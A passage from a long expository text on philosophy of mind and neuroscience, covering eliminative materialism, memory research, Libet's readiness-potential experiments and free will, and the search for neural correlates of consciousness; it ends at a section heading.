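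Folk psychology might survive even if people had networks like the one trained on sixteen sentences. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* observes that quantum physics fails to vindicate our ordinary picture of medium-sized objects, yet this does not mean there are no tables or chairs. But people expect little of a table beyond holding things up. If the ordinary idea of belief requires that beliefs can act separately, as Hopkins's case suggests, then a network in which nothing could act separately would directly conflict with that idea.

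### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

Many people's first reaction to eliminative materialism is that it refutes itself. In its simplest form, the objection is that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one belief. In *Saving Belief*, which has a chapter called "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide", Baker (1987) argues that we cannot do without concepts such as belief.

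Eliminativists answer that the objection assumes that asserting requires believing, which is part of the folk psychology they reject. Patricia Churchland compared it with a defence of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made living things alive. Someone in the seventeenth century might have argued that anyone who denied that vital spirit exists must lack it and so be dead, which would make the denial meaningless.

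The comparison shows that the objection begs the question. But biologists could eventually explain what it is to be alive, while eliminativists have not yet explained what it is to assert something, if not to express a belief. Some say that another state will take over belief's role. The encyclopedia article *Eliminative Materialism, Eliminativism* calls this state "schmelief" and gives the obvious reply that it sounds like belief with some revisions.

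Paul Boghossian made the objection harder to answer. He said that arguments against the content of beliefs work equally well against the content of sentences. If no sentence has content, then no sentence is true, including "There are no beliefs". Eliminativists could accept that truth is not the right standard for a theory. Paul Churchland imagines people who communicate in an efficient new kind of language whose strings of words are neither true nor false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey thought the need for such a replacement made eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent. That seems fair, since one can state the view without contradiction, but its defenders still need a great deal of theory that nobody has written.

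### Folk psychology's successes

In 1987 Fodor argued that folk psychology predicts behavior too well to be badly wrong. In his example, a stranger phones from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. He accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight, and on Tuesday he very probably walks off it. Anyone can predict this from what he said, given some assumptions about what he wants and believes, though nobody could have predicted it from the state of his neurons.

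Eliminativists usually reply that false theories can also predict well, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did. But as Ramsey and colleagues themselves point out, Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets moved, not about whether they existed. The crystal spheres that were supposed to carry the planets, however, turned out not to exist. The success of folk psychology is good evidence that it picks out something real, but philosophers still disagree about whether beliefs are more like the planets or the spheres.

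Some of everyday psychology's success may also have a simpler explanation. People mostly keep appointments and stop at red lights, and one can predict this without considering their beliefs. People are also worse than they suppose at identifying their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had affected them. Like the split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel, they offered a plausible reason that was not the cause. This is evidence against trusting people's explanations of what they do, but it does not show that the shoppers had no beliefs about the stockings.

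Dennett avoids the question of what is inside people's heads by treating beliefs as real patterns in behaviour. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. A simple rule uses each square's neighbours to determine whether it will be on at the next step. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Somebody who notices this can say where the glider will be after 400 steps without working out each square in turn. Although no square moves, Dennett says the pattern is real because a person who overlooked it would have to do the full calculation. Someone who predicts a person's behaviour from her beliefs has likewise found a real pattern.

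Dennett's view that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour is attractive, but it defends belief less well than it seems to. An alchemist who said that a substance was ensouled by mercury had also noticed a real pattern, since shiny things that melt have something in common, but his claim was still false. Patterns in behaviour also may not settle which of Clouseau's beliefs made him suspect the butler, because either would have had the same result. Dennett could say that there is sometimes no fact about which belief was responsible, but he would then be keeping beliefs by giving up part of what people think about them.

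### Stich changes his mind

How much of the ordinary idea of belief can be wrong before we should say that there are no beliefs? Stephen Stich, one of the three who built the networks, came to think that this question had no good answer. He first explained why in 1991, in a reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, who had proposed a way of reconciling beliefs with neural networks.

Eliminativists argue that folk psychology is false, and conclude that the word "belief" refers to nothing. That conclusion requires a premise about how words refer. On one theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of what people say when they use it, so if nearly everything people say about beliefs is wrong, there are no beliefs. On another theory, a word refers to whatever originally led people to use it, however mistaken they were about it, so "belief" might refer to some brain state that nobody has yet described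 correctly. Ramsey and colleagues quote Lycan, who expected something like this. They object that on such a view phlogiston would exist too, because we could say that it was oxygen all along and that chemists had been mistaken about it.

Neither theory of reference gives the right answer for every past case, and Stich saw no principled way to find one that did. This is a problem both for people who say that beliefs exist and for people who deny it, and it means that brain research alone cannot settle their dispute. But such research can show whether scientists need the category of belief, and whether they do better by dividing it.

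### How memory came apart

Memory is the best example of what can happen to an everyday mental category. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Scientists called him H.M. and kept his name secret until his death in 2008.

The operation reduced his seizures, but afterwards he could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold something in mind for as long as he concentrated on it. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he did so for about 15 minutes by rehearsing a scheme he had worked out with its digits. A minute after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and that she had asked him to remember it.

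Milner also asked him to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while looking at his hand only in a mirror, which everyone finds awkward at first. Over three days he got much better at it, although each day he didn't remember trying it before. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that other people with amnesia could learn to read words in mirror writing as quickly as anyone else. They described this as a difference between knowing how and knowing that.

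When brain damage spares one ability and impairs another, the spared ability might simply be the easier one. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 by asking people to predict rain or sunshine from sets of cards that were only loosely related to the weather. People with amnesia gradually improved at the task but remembered little about the session, while people with Parkinson's disease remembered the session well but were slow to improve. Since each group did well where the other did badly, the two kinds of learning probably depend on at least partly different processes. Brain damage can also impair memory for events while largely sparing memory for facts. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus who had learned a great deal at school but could not remember what had happened to them that day.

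Nobody concluded from this that memory does not exist. Psychologists now distinguish working memory, skills, knowledge of facts and memory of events, but they still use the general word. These distinctions were already partly familiar from common sense. People knew that remembering how to ride a bicycle was unlike remembering a date, but they did not know that a person could lose the ability to learn dates and still be able to learn to ride.

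These findings also bear on the argument from neural networks. Training a network with widely shared weights on new material alone often erases much of what it had learned. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this because the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, keeping them fairly separate, while the cortex slowly builds general knowledge in shared connections. On their theory, H.M. had lost the fast storage that lets most people learn in a moment that the car keys are in the refrigerator. If they are right, human memory is only partly like the network that judged sentences about dogs and fish.

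Work on mice supports the idea of separate memories. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled the cells in part of the hippocampus that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They later switched those cells on with light while giving the mouse a shock in a different box. When they returned it to the first box it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there, and it did not freeze in a third box. They had apparently added one false memory without making the mouse afraid of boxes in general. The experiment does not show whether a mouse's fear of a box counts as a belief.

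### Rebuilding mental categories from brain scans

Studies of patients changed the concept of memory one distinction at a time. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University and others have tried to revise mental categories on a much larger scale. He helped create the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue of mental concepts and the tasks psychologists use to study them, and then in 2021 was part of the team that made the largest attempt so far.

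Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, used computers to read 18,155 brain-imaging articles. They looked for 1,683 terms for mental functions and the tasks that test them, and recorded which of 118 brain structures each article reported. For every term and structure they calculated how much more often the two appeared in the same article than they would by chance:

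log [ P(term and structure) / (P(term) × P(structure)) ]

For example, if 10% of articles mention fear and 20% report activity in the amygdala, both should appear in 2% of articles by chance. If both appear in 6%, the score is the logarithm of three. The team grouped structures with similar scores across all the terms, then chose the terms that best represented each group.

They could divide the brain into anywhere from two to 50 groups. With six, the terms that best represented the groups were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Emotion had no group of its own, and many emotional terms were grouped with memory. With eight, memory and emotion separated into a group centred on the hippocampus and a group centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory divided further, separating encoding from recall and memory for facts from memory for events. Some of these divisions matched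 distinctions that psychologists had drawn from patients, but the computer derived them from articles by people who already knew about those distinctions.

The team compared their six groups of terms with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), categories that experts at the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up to guide research on mental illness. In articles the team had set aside for testing, the reported brain activity predicted the terms in their own groups better than it predicted those in RDoC's. It was even worse at predicting the terms in the categories of psychiatrists' standard diagnostic manual.

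Beam and colleagues acknowledge that no single number of groups is best, and that researchers' habits affect what the articles contain. The main limitation for eliminativism is that every term came from an existing list, so the method can show that psychologists have grouped their terms badly but cannot produce a category that nobody has thought of.

More recent studies derive categories from brain scans. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025), by Quah, Jo and colleagues, analysed 84 maps of brain activity during various tasks, from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. A model that split RDoC's "cognitive systems" category and added a factor common to all the tasks fitted the maps better than RDoC's own categories did. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, by Quah,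 Madsen and colleagues, repeated the comparison on 741 individuals, and the categories derived from the data again fitted better. But they still didn't describe brain activity well. On a standard measure of error, for which researchers usually want a value below about 0.08, the new models averaged 0.16 in the first group of participants, compared with 0.21 for RDoC's.

Both teams recommend revising the old categories. Some philosophers use "eliminativism" for the milder proposal of dropping a category from science because its members have too little in common. Paul Griffiths has argued this about emotion, and Edouard Machery about concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is not really elimination, because the members of the dropped category still exist, just as weeds exist even though botanists have no use for the category.

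One of the futures Paul Churchland imagines is less clearly an elimination of beliefs than he says. In it, scientists find that a person's state at any moment is a complicated shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and that a sentence she would confidently assert is a one-dimensional projection of part of that shape, like a shadow. He concludes that there are no beliefs. But he also says the projection carries real information about the shape, so one could also conclude that people had been describing something real, though very incompletely.

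### What evidence would count

Experiments can test folk psychology's central law about belief and desire. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything. Those that had been made ill pressed it less than the others did, although they had never been ill after pressing it. The simplest explanation is that they expected pressing to produce pellets and no longer wanted any.

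After much longer training, rats in similar experiments kept pressing the lever out of habit, whether or not they wanted the pellets. In 2004, Henry Yin and colleagues damaged one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and found that even rats with long training then pressed less for food they had come to dislike. So brains seem to contain something like belief and desire working together, and a partly separate system that can produce the same behaviour without them. This is evidence against eliminating belief and desire, but it also suggests that folk psychology attributes too much behaviour to them.

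We may need to divide the everyday idea of desire into wanting and enjoying, because the two seem to depend on different processes. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would not seek or eat food, but still made their usual expressions of pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths.

Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, doubts that beliefs are real. If something is real, he argues, independent ways of detecting it should agree, and different ways of detecting beliefs often do not. For example, many people who sincerely say they have no racial preference are slower to sort faces and words in an implicit association test when Black faces and pleasant words share a response key. But the test may be measuring associations rather than beliefs, and a person's score can change considerably from one day to the next. The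 case against belief would be much stronger if what people said conflicted with what they did on ordinary subjects, such as where they had left their keys.

The best evidence for eliminativism would be a theory that predicted as much as folk psychology does, including Fodor's arrival in Arizona, and also explained learning and mental illness, without mentioning anything that functioned as a belief. Nobody has such a theory. A more modest test would use a method like Ramirez's on a creature that can draw conclusions. Researchers would teach it two facts, each sufficient for the same conclusion, and then silence the cells that stored one of them. If the creature could still reach the conclusion from the other fact, the two would be separate in the way that Clouseau's beliefs are supposed to be in folk psychology. If every attempt to silence one fact also disrupted the other, along with much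 else that the creature knew, its brain would resemble the network that Ramsey and his colleagues described.

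## Libet's experiment and free will

Folk psychology assumes that people have beliefs and desires, and that they can consciously decide what to do. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, compared the timing of such decisions with the timing of brain activity. Many people have taken his results to show that nobody has free will.

### Flicking a wrist

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that the voltage at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative for a second or so before a person makes a voluntary movement. They called this the readiness potential. It is only a few millionths of a volt and is hard to see in the recording of a single movement, so researchers average recordings of many movements, aligned by the moment the person moved.

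In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues tested whether people become aware of wanting to move as early as the readiness potential begins. They analysed data from five students, who each watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first lap, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, usually with instructions not to plan ahead. A few seconds later, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, which the team averaged over 40 movements at a time.

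| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the student had planned some of the movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, if all the movements were spontaneous | 535 ms |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms |

The 535 ms figure comes from 20 sets of spontaneous movements, in which the readiness potential began on average 343 ms before the reported wish to move. In five other sets, it began later, about 270 ms before the movement.

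To check the reports, the team gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they had felt each one. On average, the times they gave were 47 ms too early. If they made the same error about wanting to move, they became aware of wanting to move only about 150 ms before moving.

### The missing steps

To get from these times to the conclusion that nobody has free will, one needs an argument like this:

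1. The readiness potential begins about half a second before a spontaneous movement.
2. People report becoming aware of wanting to move about a fifth of a second before it.
3. These reports are roughly accurate.
4. The start of the readiness potential is the brain's decision to move.
5. The brain therefore decides to move before the person is aware of wanting to.
6. An act is free only if a conscious decision starts it.
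7. Other voluntary acts begin in the same way as these wrist movements.
8. Therefore nobody acts freely.

The experiment supports only the first two steps. The third, fourth, sixth and seventh are linking premises. Further experiments can test the third, fourth and seventh, but the sixth is a claim about what free will is.

Libet accepted that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, and he was willing to generalise from wrist movements to other voluntary acts. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he compared this to physicists measuring the charge on one electron and then knowing it for all electrons. But physicists have good reason to think that all electrons are alike, and nobody has a comparable reason to think that all decisions are.

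### Libet's veto

Libet nevertheless thought that people might have free will, because they can stop a movement that the brain has started. If someone becomes aware of an urge 150 ms before moving and cannot stop the movement in the last 50 ms, they have about 100 ms to veto it. His volunteers said they sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it. He added that this view fits religious morality, since most of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions.

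The obvious objection is that the veto may also begin unconsciously. Libet replied that no theory of mind and brain, not even the identity theory, requires specific neural activity to precede and determine a conscious veto. But Lavazza (2016) notes in *Free Will and Neuroscience* that later researchers found neural activity preceding people's decisions to hold back. Libet had no independent reason to treat the veto so differently from the decision to act.

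The veto is more useful as evidence about the readiness potential. When Libet's team asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then cancel at the last moment, a large readiness potential appeared anyway. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues programmed a computer to detect the readiness potential as it happened and show a stop signal. People could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 ms before they would have moved. This shows that the start of the readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to moving, although the brain may already have decided to move by then, since people can reverse their decisions.

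### How random drift can look like preparation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the readiness potential may not be preparation for movement. Psychologists often explain how people judge an unclear picture by supposing that the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Libet's task provides no evidence about when to move, but Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain uses the same mechanism, and that random fluctuations in brain activity largely determine when the total reaches the threshold.

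In their model, the total *x* changes during each short time step Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = *I*Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t* − *kx*Δ*t*

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, explain what each term does:

- *I*Δ*t* is a constant push towards moving, which reflects the person's knowledge that they are supposed to move at some point.
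- *cξ*√Δ*t* is noise. At each step *ξ* is a new random number, as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* sets the size of the fluctuations.
- *kx*Δ*t* is a leak. The higher *x* is, the faster it drains away.

Suppose *I* is 0.11, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would level off at 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and the person would never move. If *c* is 0.1, noise typically carries *x* about 0.1 above or below that level, so *x* will eventually cross the threshold.

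Suppose that researchers line up many runs of this model by the moment *x* crosses the threshold, and average the values of *x* leading up to it. Because *x* changes only a little at each step, it must have been close to the threshold just before crossing. A second earlier it was probably lower, and several seconds earlier it could have been anywhere in its usual range. The average therefore curves smoothly up to the threshold, although nothing in any single run began to prepare for a movement. The average also leaves out every occasion when *x* nearly reached the threshold and fell back, because no movement followed. Similarly, if someone lined up many share prices by the day each first reached £100, the average would climb towards £100 even if every price had moved at random.

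Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long volunteers waited before moving. With the same settings, the model's average output, inverted because the readiness potential is negative, closely matched the volunteers' readiness potential until about 150 ms before the movement (*r*² = 0.96).

They also tested a new prediction, that if the activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when somebody interrupts. They played clicks at unpredictable times and asked people to press a button as soon as they heard one. In the fastest third of responses, the voltage had been drifting in the negative direction since well before the click. Nobody could have been preparing for the click, though some people might have been about to press the button anyway.

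Other evidence is less favourable to the model. Bogler and colleagues point out that the constant push contributes more than the noise. In their simulations with the 2012 settings, 53% of runs crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the push was still raising the average. They also say that a model without noise during the build-up, in which activity rises in a straight line at a rate that varies between trials, can explain the data in a similar way. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues found that EEG recordings became more alike across trials before self-initiated actions than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this result only if the noise decreased before the movement.

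No one knows what the fluctuations are, either. One suggestion is that they include signals from the body, and earlier studies had linked the readiness potential to breathing. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (2026) attributes that link to another problem with lining up data by movement. People tend to move at a particular point in the breath, and the readiness potential also depends on when they move, so breathing and the readiness potential seem connected even in simulated data where they are not. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) had 78 people do Libet's task after holding a hand in cold water. The cold water did not affect their timing.

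The premise that the readiness potential begins with a decision is now hard to defend. In Schurger's model, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement, which is roughly when people report becoming aware of wanting to move. In the straight-line model, too, nothing in particular happens when the average begins to rise. But neither model implies that people consciously control when they move. If a random fluctuation determines when someone flicks a wrist, the person has not consciously chosen the moment.

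### Asking people what they intend

Other researchers have repeatedly found that the readiness potential begins before people say they want to move, but their results differ on how long before. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes replications in which the average reported time of the intention ranged from 355 ms to 74 ms before the movement. Events after the movement can also change the reported time. Lavazza describes an experiment by William Banks and Eve Isham, who played a sound 5 to 60 ms after people pressed a button. The later the sound, the later people said they had intended to press. They seem to have worked out when they intended to act partly from when they thought they had acted.

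Interrupting people before they move avoids this problem. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a space bar whenever they felt like it. In roughly half the trials, a tone signalled them to stop, and they then said whether they had been preparing to move. The voltage before the tone did not differ reliably between "yes" and "no" answers. A build-up like the readiness potential appeared only when the tone came too late for them to stop. An earlier study had found such a build-up before "yes" answers, and Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce that result by adding the trials in which people failed to stop to the "yes" trials.

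Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard reached a different conclusion with a more natural task in *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026). Touch typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type and, if so, which word. Huang and colleagues estimated that the typists were aware of an intention more than a second before they would have typed. Activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before the tone when the typists said they had been about to type.

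Movements that were too late to stop probably do not explain the disagreement, because Huang's team excluded cases in which people seemed to have carried on typing. The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. Someone about to type "zebra" has a definite intention to report, whereas someone who might press a space bar at any moment has very little to notice. The one-second estimate depends on a statistical model of when the typists would have continued, but if the estimate is even roughly right, Libet's 200 ms is a poor guide to when people become aware of more meaningful intentions.

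### Donations and balloons

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared such choices with choices that had consequences. They showed 18 people the names of two charities and asked them to press a key with the left or right hand. In deliberate trials, the key determined which charity would receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed.

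People took 2.3 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 1.0 second over arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time. Their arbitrary choices did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

The arbitrary choices produced a clear readiness potential, but the deliberate ones did not. The first analysis was inconclusive about whether deliberate choices produced a small readiness potential or none. When the team measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement, the evidence moderately favoured none. When they analysed each person separately, 14 of the 18 showed a significant negative trend in voltage before arbitrary choices, and five did before deliberate ones. The difference between the two kinds of choice remained when the team compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary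 ones, so the extra thinking time probably does not explain it.

This is good evidence against generalising from Libet's students to people making choices that matter, but it doesn't show that deliberate choices begin consciously. In the team's model, a different part of the brain compares the charities and triggers the movement when support for one reaches a threshold, and that process might be just as unconscious.

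In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for such a process in 49 adults. In free trials, people saw a balloon in two colours and chose one. In forced trials, the balloon had only one colour. In both, they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided. On average, this took 1.10 seconds in free trials and 0.86 seconds in forced trials.

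One EEG signal, strongest towards the back of the head, rose faster when people decided faster, but reached about the same level just before the key press whatever the speed. Researchers had already found this pattern when people judge what they see, and take it as a sign that the brain is accumulating evidence. The signal appeared in both free and forced choices, with no reliable difference in its size just before the key press. A free choice of colour therefore seems to develop gradually, much as a judgement about a picture does. This is some evidence against the idea that free choices have a distinctive signal of their own, although choosing a balloon is a trivial decision.

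### Predicting a choice

Some researchers have tried to predict people's choices from brain activity, to show that the brain decides early. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used fMRI to scan people who were choosing whether to press a button with the left or right hand. A computer program used patterns of activity in the frontal and parietal cortex to predict the choice up to seven seconds before people said they had made it. The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

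A program can predict a choice from a brain scan without detecting a decision. Schurger, the philosopher Adina Roskies and Maoz point out in *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, published in Scientific American, that accuracy of 60% might reflect only a leaning towards one side. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska found that they could predict this kind of choice about as well from the person's previous choices alone, because people who are trying to be spontaneous tend to fall into patterns.

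Itzhak Fried and colleagues got much better results in 2011 by recording single neurons in 12 people. According to Lavazza, they used 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and could predict a decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 ms before the person was aware of it. These results are harder to dismiss, but if a fluctuating signal triggers movement when it crosses a threshold, it is more likely to cross soon when it is already high. Someone who knows the signal's level could therefore predict many movements before it is settled that they will happen.

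### What people mean by free will

Even if the brain did decide first, the conclusion that people lack free will would still depend on the premise that a free act must start with a conscious decision. Philosophers' accounts of free will differ too much for any one experiment to test them all.

Compatibilists think that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. On a typical version, someone acts freely if she acts for her own reasons, nobody is forcing her, and she would have responded to good reasons to do something else. A compatibilist who is also a physicalist expects every decision to have causes in the brain, including some that the person is not aware of. But she would worry about evidence that people's conscious reasoning makes no difference to what they do.

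The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks Libet's experiment is poor evidence against free will, partly because it doesn't separate wanting from intending. Triggiani and colleagues, including Mele and Roskies, illustrate the difference with a man who wants to go to two parties that are on at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. He doesn't intend to go to either until he decides between them. Libet let the students in his experiment report a "wanting", an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", as if these were the same. The brain activity half a second before a movement might therefore reflect an urge that the person has not yet decided to act on.

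Mele also distinguishes intentions to act now from intentions to act later. Libet's students had consciously decided to flick their wrists when they agreed to take part, and without that decision there would have been no movements to measure. In a 1997 experiment that Mele cites, Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the next month to write down when and where they would do it. All the women who wrote down a plan later said they had done the examination, compared with 53% of those who did not. Conscious planning seems to have made a difference, although the study relied on the women's own reports and cannot separate the effect of being conscious of a plan from the effect of the brain activity that goes with it.

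Philosophical libertarians think that free will is incompatible with determinism and that people have it. On their view, someone who chooses freely could have chosen differently even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same. None of these experiments tests this, because nobody can rerun a moment. Predicting a choice with 80% accuracy does not show that it was determined. Nor does the noise in Schurger's model show that choices are undetermined, because the noise stands for whatever the model leaves out, which may have ordinary causes. Roskies has argued that neuroscience cannot settle whether the brain is deterministic, since neurons that seem to fire at random may be responding to unrecorded causes.

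Some libertarians make claims that an experiment can test. The dualist John Eccles expected people to become conscious of an intention before the readiness potential begins. According to an account Lavazza cites, Libet set out to test this prediction. His results count against the view that a soul must consciously start every voluntary movement before the brain begins preparing for it. Eccles could avoid this objection by accepting Schurger's interpretation that the early build-up is not preparation.

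Sceptics think that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people truly deserve praise or blame. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist, defends this view in *Determined* (2023), but he does not rely on Libet. He traces intentions back through hormones, upbringing, genes and culture to causes that the person did not choose. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz reply that a bad childhood makes some choices more likely but does not come close to determining them. Sapolsky can answer that people are hard to predict because we know too little about the causes. That may be true, but the statistics about childhood would look much the same if determinism were false, so he is assuming determinism rather than inferring it from them.

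In *Free Agents*, published the same year, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that physics leaves the future partly open, and that evolution has produced animals that can use this openness to act for their own reasons. In his account, random activity in neurons can produce options, and the animal as a whole chooses among them based on its goals. This explains well how a creature can control its own behaviour, but the explanation would work almost as well if the apparent randomness had hidden causes, so a compatibilist could accept most of it.

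Mitchell and Sapolsky agree about much of the neuroscience. They mainly disagree about whether people who act for their own reasons are free if they did not choose what made them the kind of people who have those reasons. We would learn more about how those reasons affect behaviour from more detailed brain recordings, but not whether acting for them is enough for freedom.

### From brains to blame

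In 2004 Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued that neuroscience will change how people think about punishment without changing the law's official rules. The law generally asks whether an offender was rational and knew what he was doing, not whether determinism is true. But Greene and Cohen thought that most people's sense of justice depends on a libertarian idea of free will, and that this idea would lose its appeal as neuroscientists explained more behaviour in mechanical detail. They expected that people would then punish offenders only to prevent harm, and no longer because offenders deserved it.

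Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen imagined a man called Mr Puppet. Scientists have chosen his genes and controlled his upbringing so that he will almost certainly become a criminal, and he commits murder. He is as sane and rational as other murderers, but many people feel that he is not fully to blame. Unlike Mr Puppet, other murderers were not designed to kill, but they did not choose their genes or upbringing either.

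Greene and Cohen's claim needs no moral premise if it is read as a prediction about how people will change their minds. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues gave American judges a hypothetical case about a violent psychopath. Judges who also read an explanation of the biology of psychopathy gave an average sentence of about 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 for those who did not. But learning about brains may not change attitudes as much as Greene and Cohen expected. In 2023 Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled many experiments designed to weaken belief in free will. The experiments weakened the belief slightly, but Genschow's team found no convincing evidence that this affected anything else, such as people's behavior or their desire to punish.

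Whether the judges were right to be more lenient is a normative question. To conclude from facts about genes and brains that Mr Puppet does not deserve to be punished, we need the premise that nobody deserves punishment for what results from causes beyond their control. A compatibilist can accept these facts but reject that premise. She might say that Mr Puppet is to blame because he understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons, and that the scientists are to blame as well. Even if nobody deserves to suffer, we need another moral premise to conclude that courts should punish people only to prevent harm.

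Brain science can change a particular verdict more easily when people already agree on the moral premise. Libet noted that we don't blame people for what they do during some epileptic seizures. If an EEG shows that a man was having such a seizure when he hit someone, we can excuse him without a theory of free will.

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a more difficult case in 2003. A 40-year-old teacher with no history of such behaviour began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed it, and when they came back, the tumour had grown back too. This is strong evidence that the tumour caused the urges or his failure to control them. But he had known his behaviour was wrong and had tried to hide it. Further tests might have shown how much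 harder it was for him than for other people to hold back, but someone would still have had to decide how hard it must be before a person deserves to be excused.

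## Testing rival theories of consciousness against each other

Libet had to ask his students when they became aware of wanting to move, because no recording could show this. In 1990 Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch urged their colleagues to find out which brain activity goes with awareness and to leave the philosophical arguments for later. They were looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, where the correlate of an experience is the minimal brain activity sufficient for it. "Minimal" rules out things like the blood supply, which every experience needs but which does not determine its content. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) credits Crick with making consciousness a legitimate subject for scientists.

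Researchers can look for a correlate by keeping the image the same while the experience changes. If they show a face to one eye and a house to the other, the person usually sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. In the 1990s Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report such switches with levers while they recorded from single neurons. Only about a fifth of the neurons they tested in the earliest visual areas of the cortex changed their activity in line with the monkeys' reports, compared with about nine tenths in part of the temporal lobe.

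Neurons whose activity matches what a person reports seeing may have more to do with reporting than with seeing. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues inferred what people were seeing from their reflexive eye movements and pupil size, so nobody had to press a button. Much of the usual frontal lobe activity when perception switches then disappeared. But in 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues used a similar method with monkeys and found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, whose activity matched what the animals saw even though they made no report. Even these methods depend on reports, because people first had to say what they saw to show that their eye movements were a good guide to it.

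A more recent preprint, described in The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), found that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks the image. This makes the search for the neural correlate of awareness look harder. If activity can track an image that the viewer is not aware of, that activity is not sufficient for awareness and is not its correlate.

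At a 1998 conference on the neural correlates of consciousness, Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find a clear one within 25 years, as Chalmers recalled in an interview with WYSO (2023). Researchers identified many candidates, but Lepauvre and Melloni, in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, found no consensus after twenty years of work. Koch conceded in New York in June 2023 and handed over a bottle of Madeira. Finding the correlate was supposed to be the easier question, since it would not explain why that neural activity comes with any experience at all.

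### A broadcast or a structure

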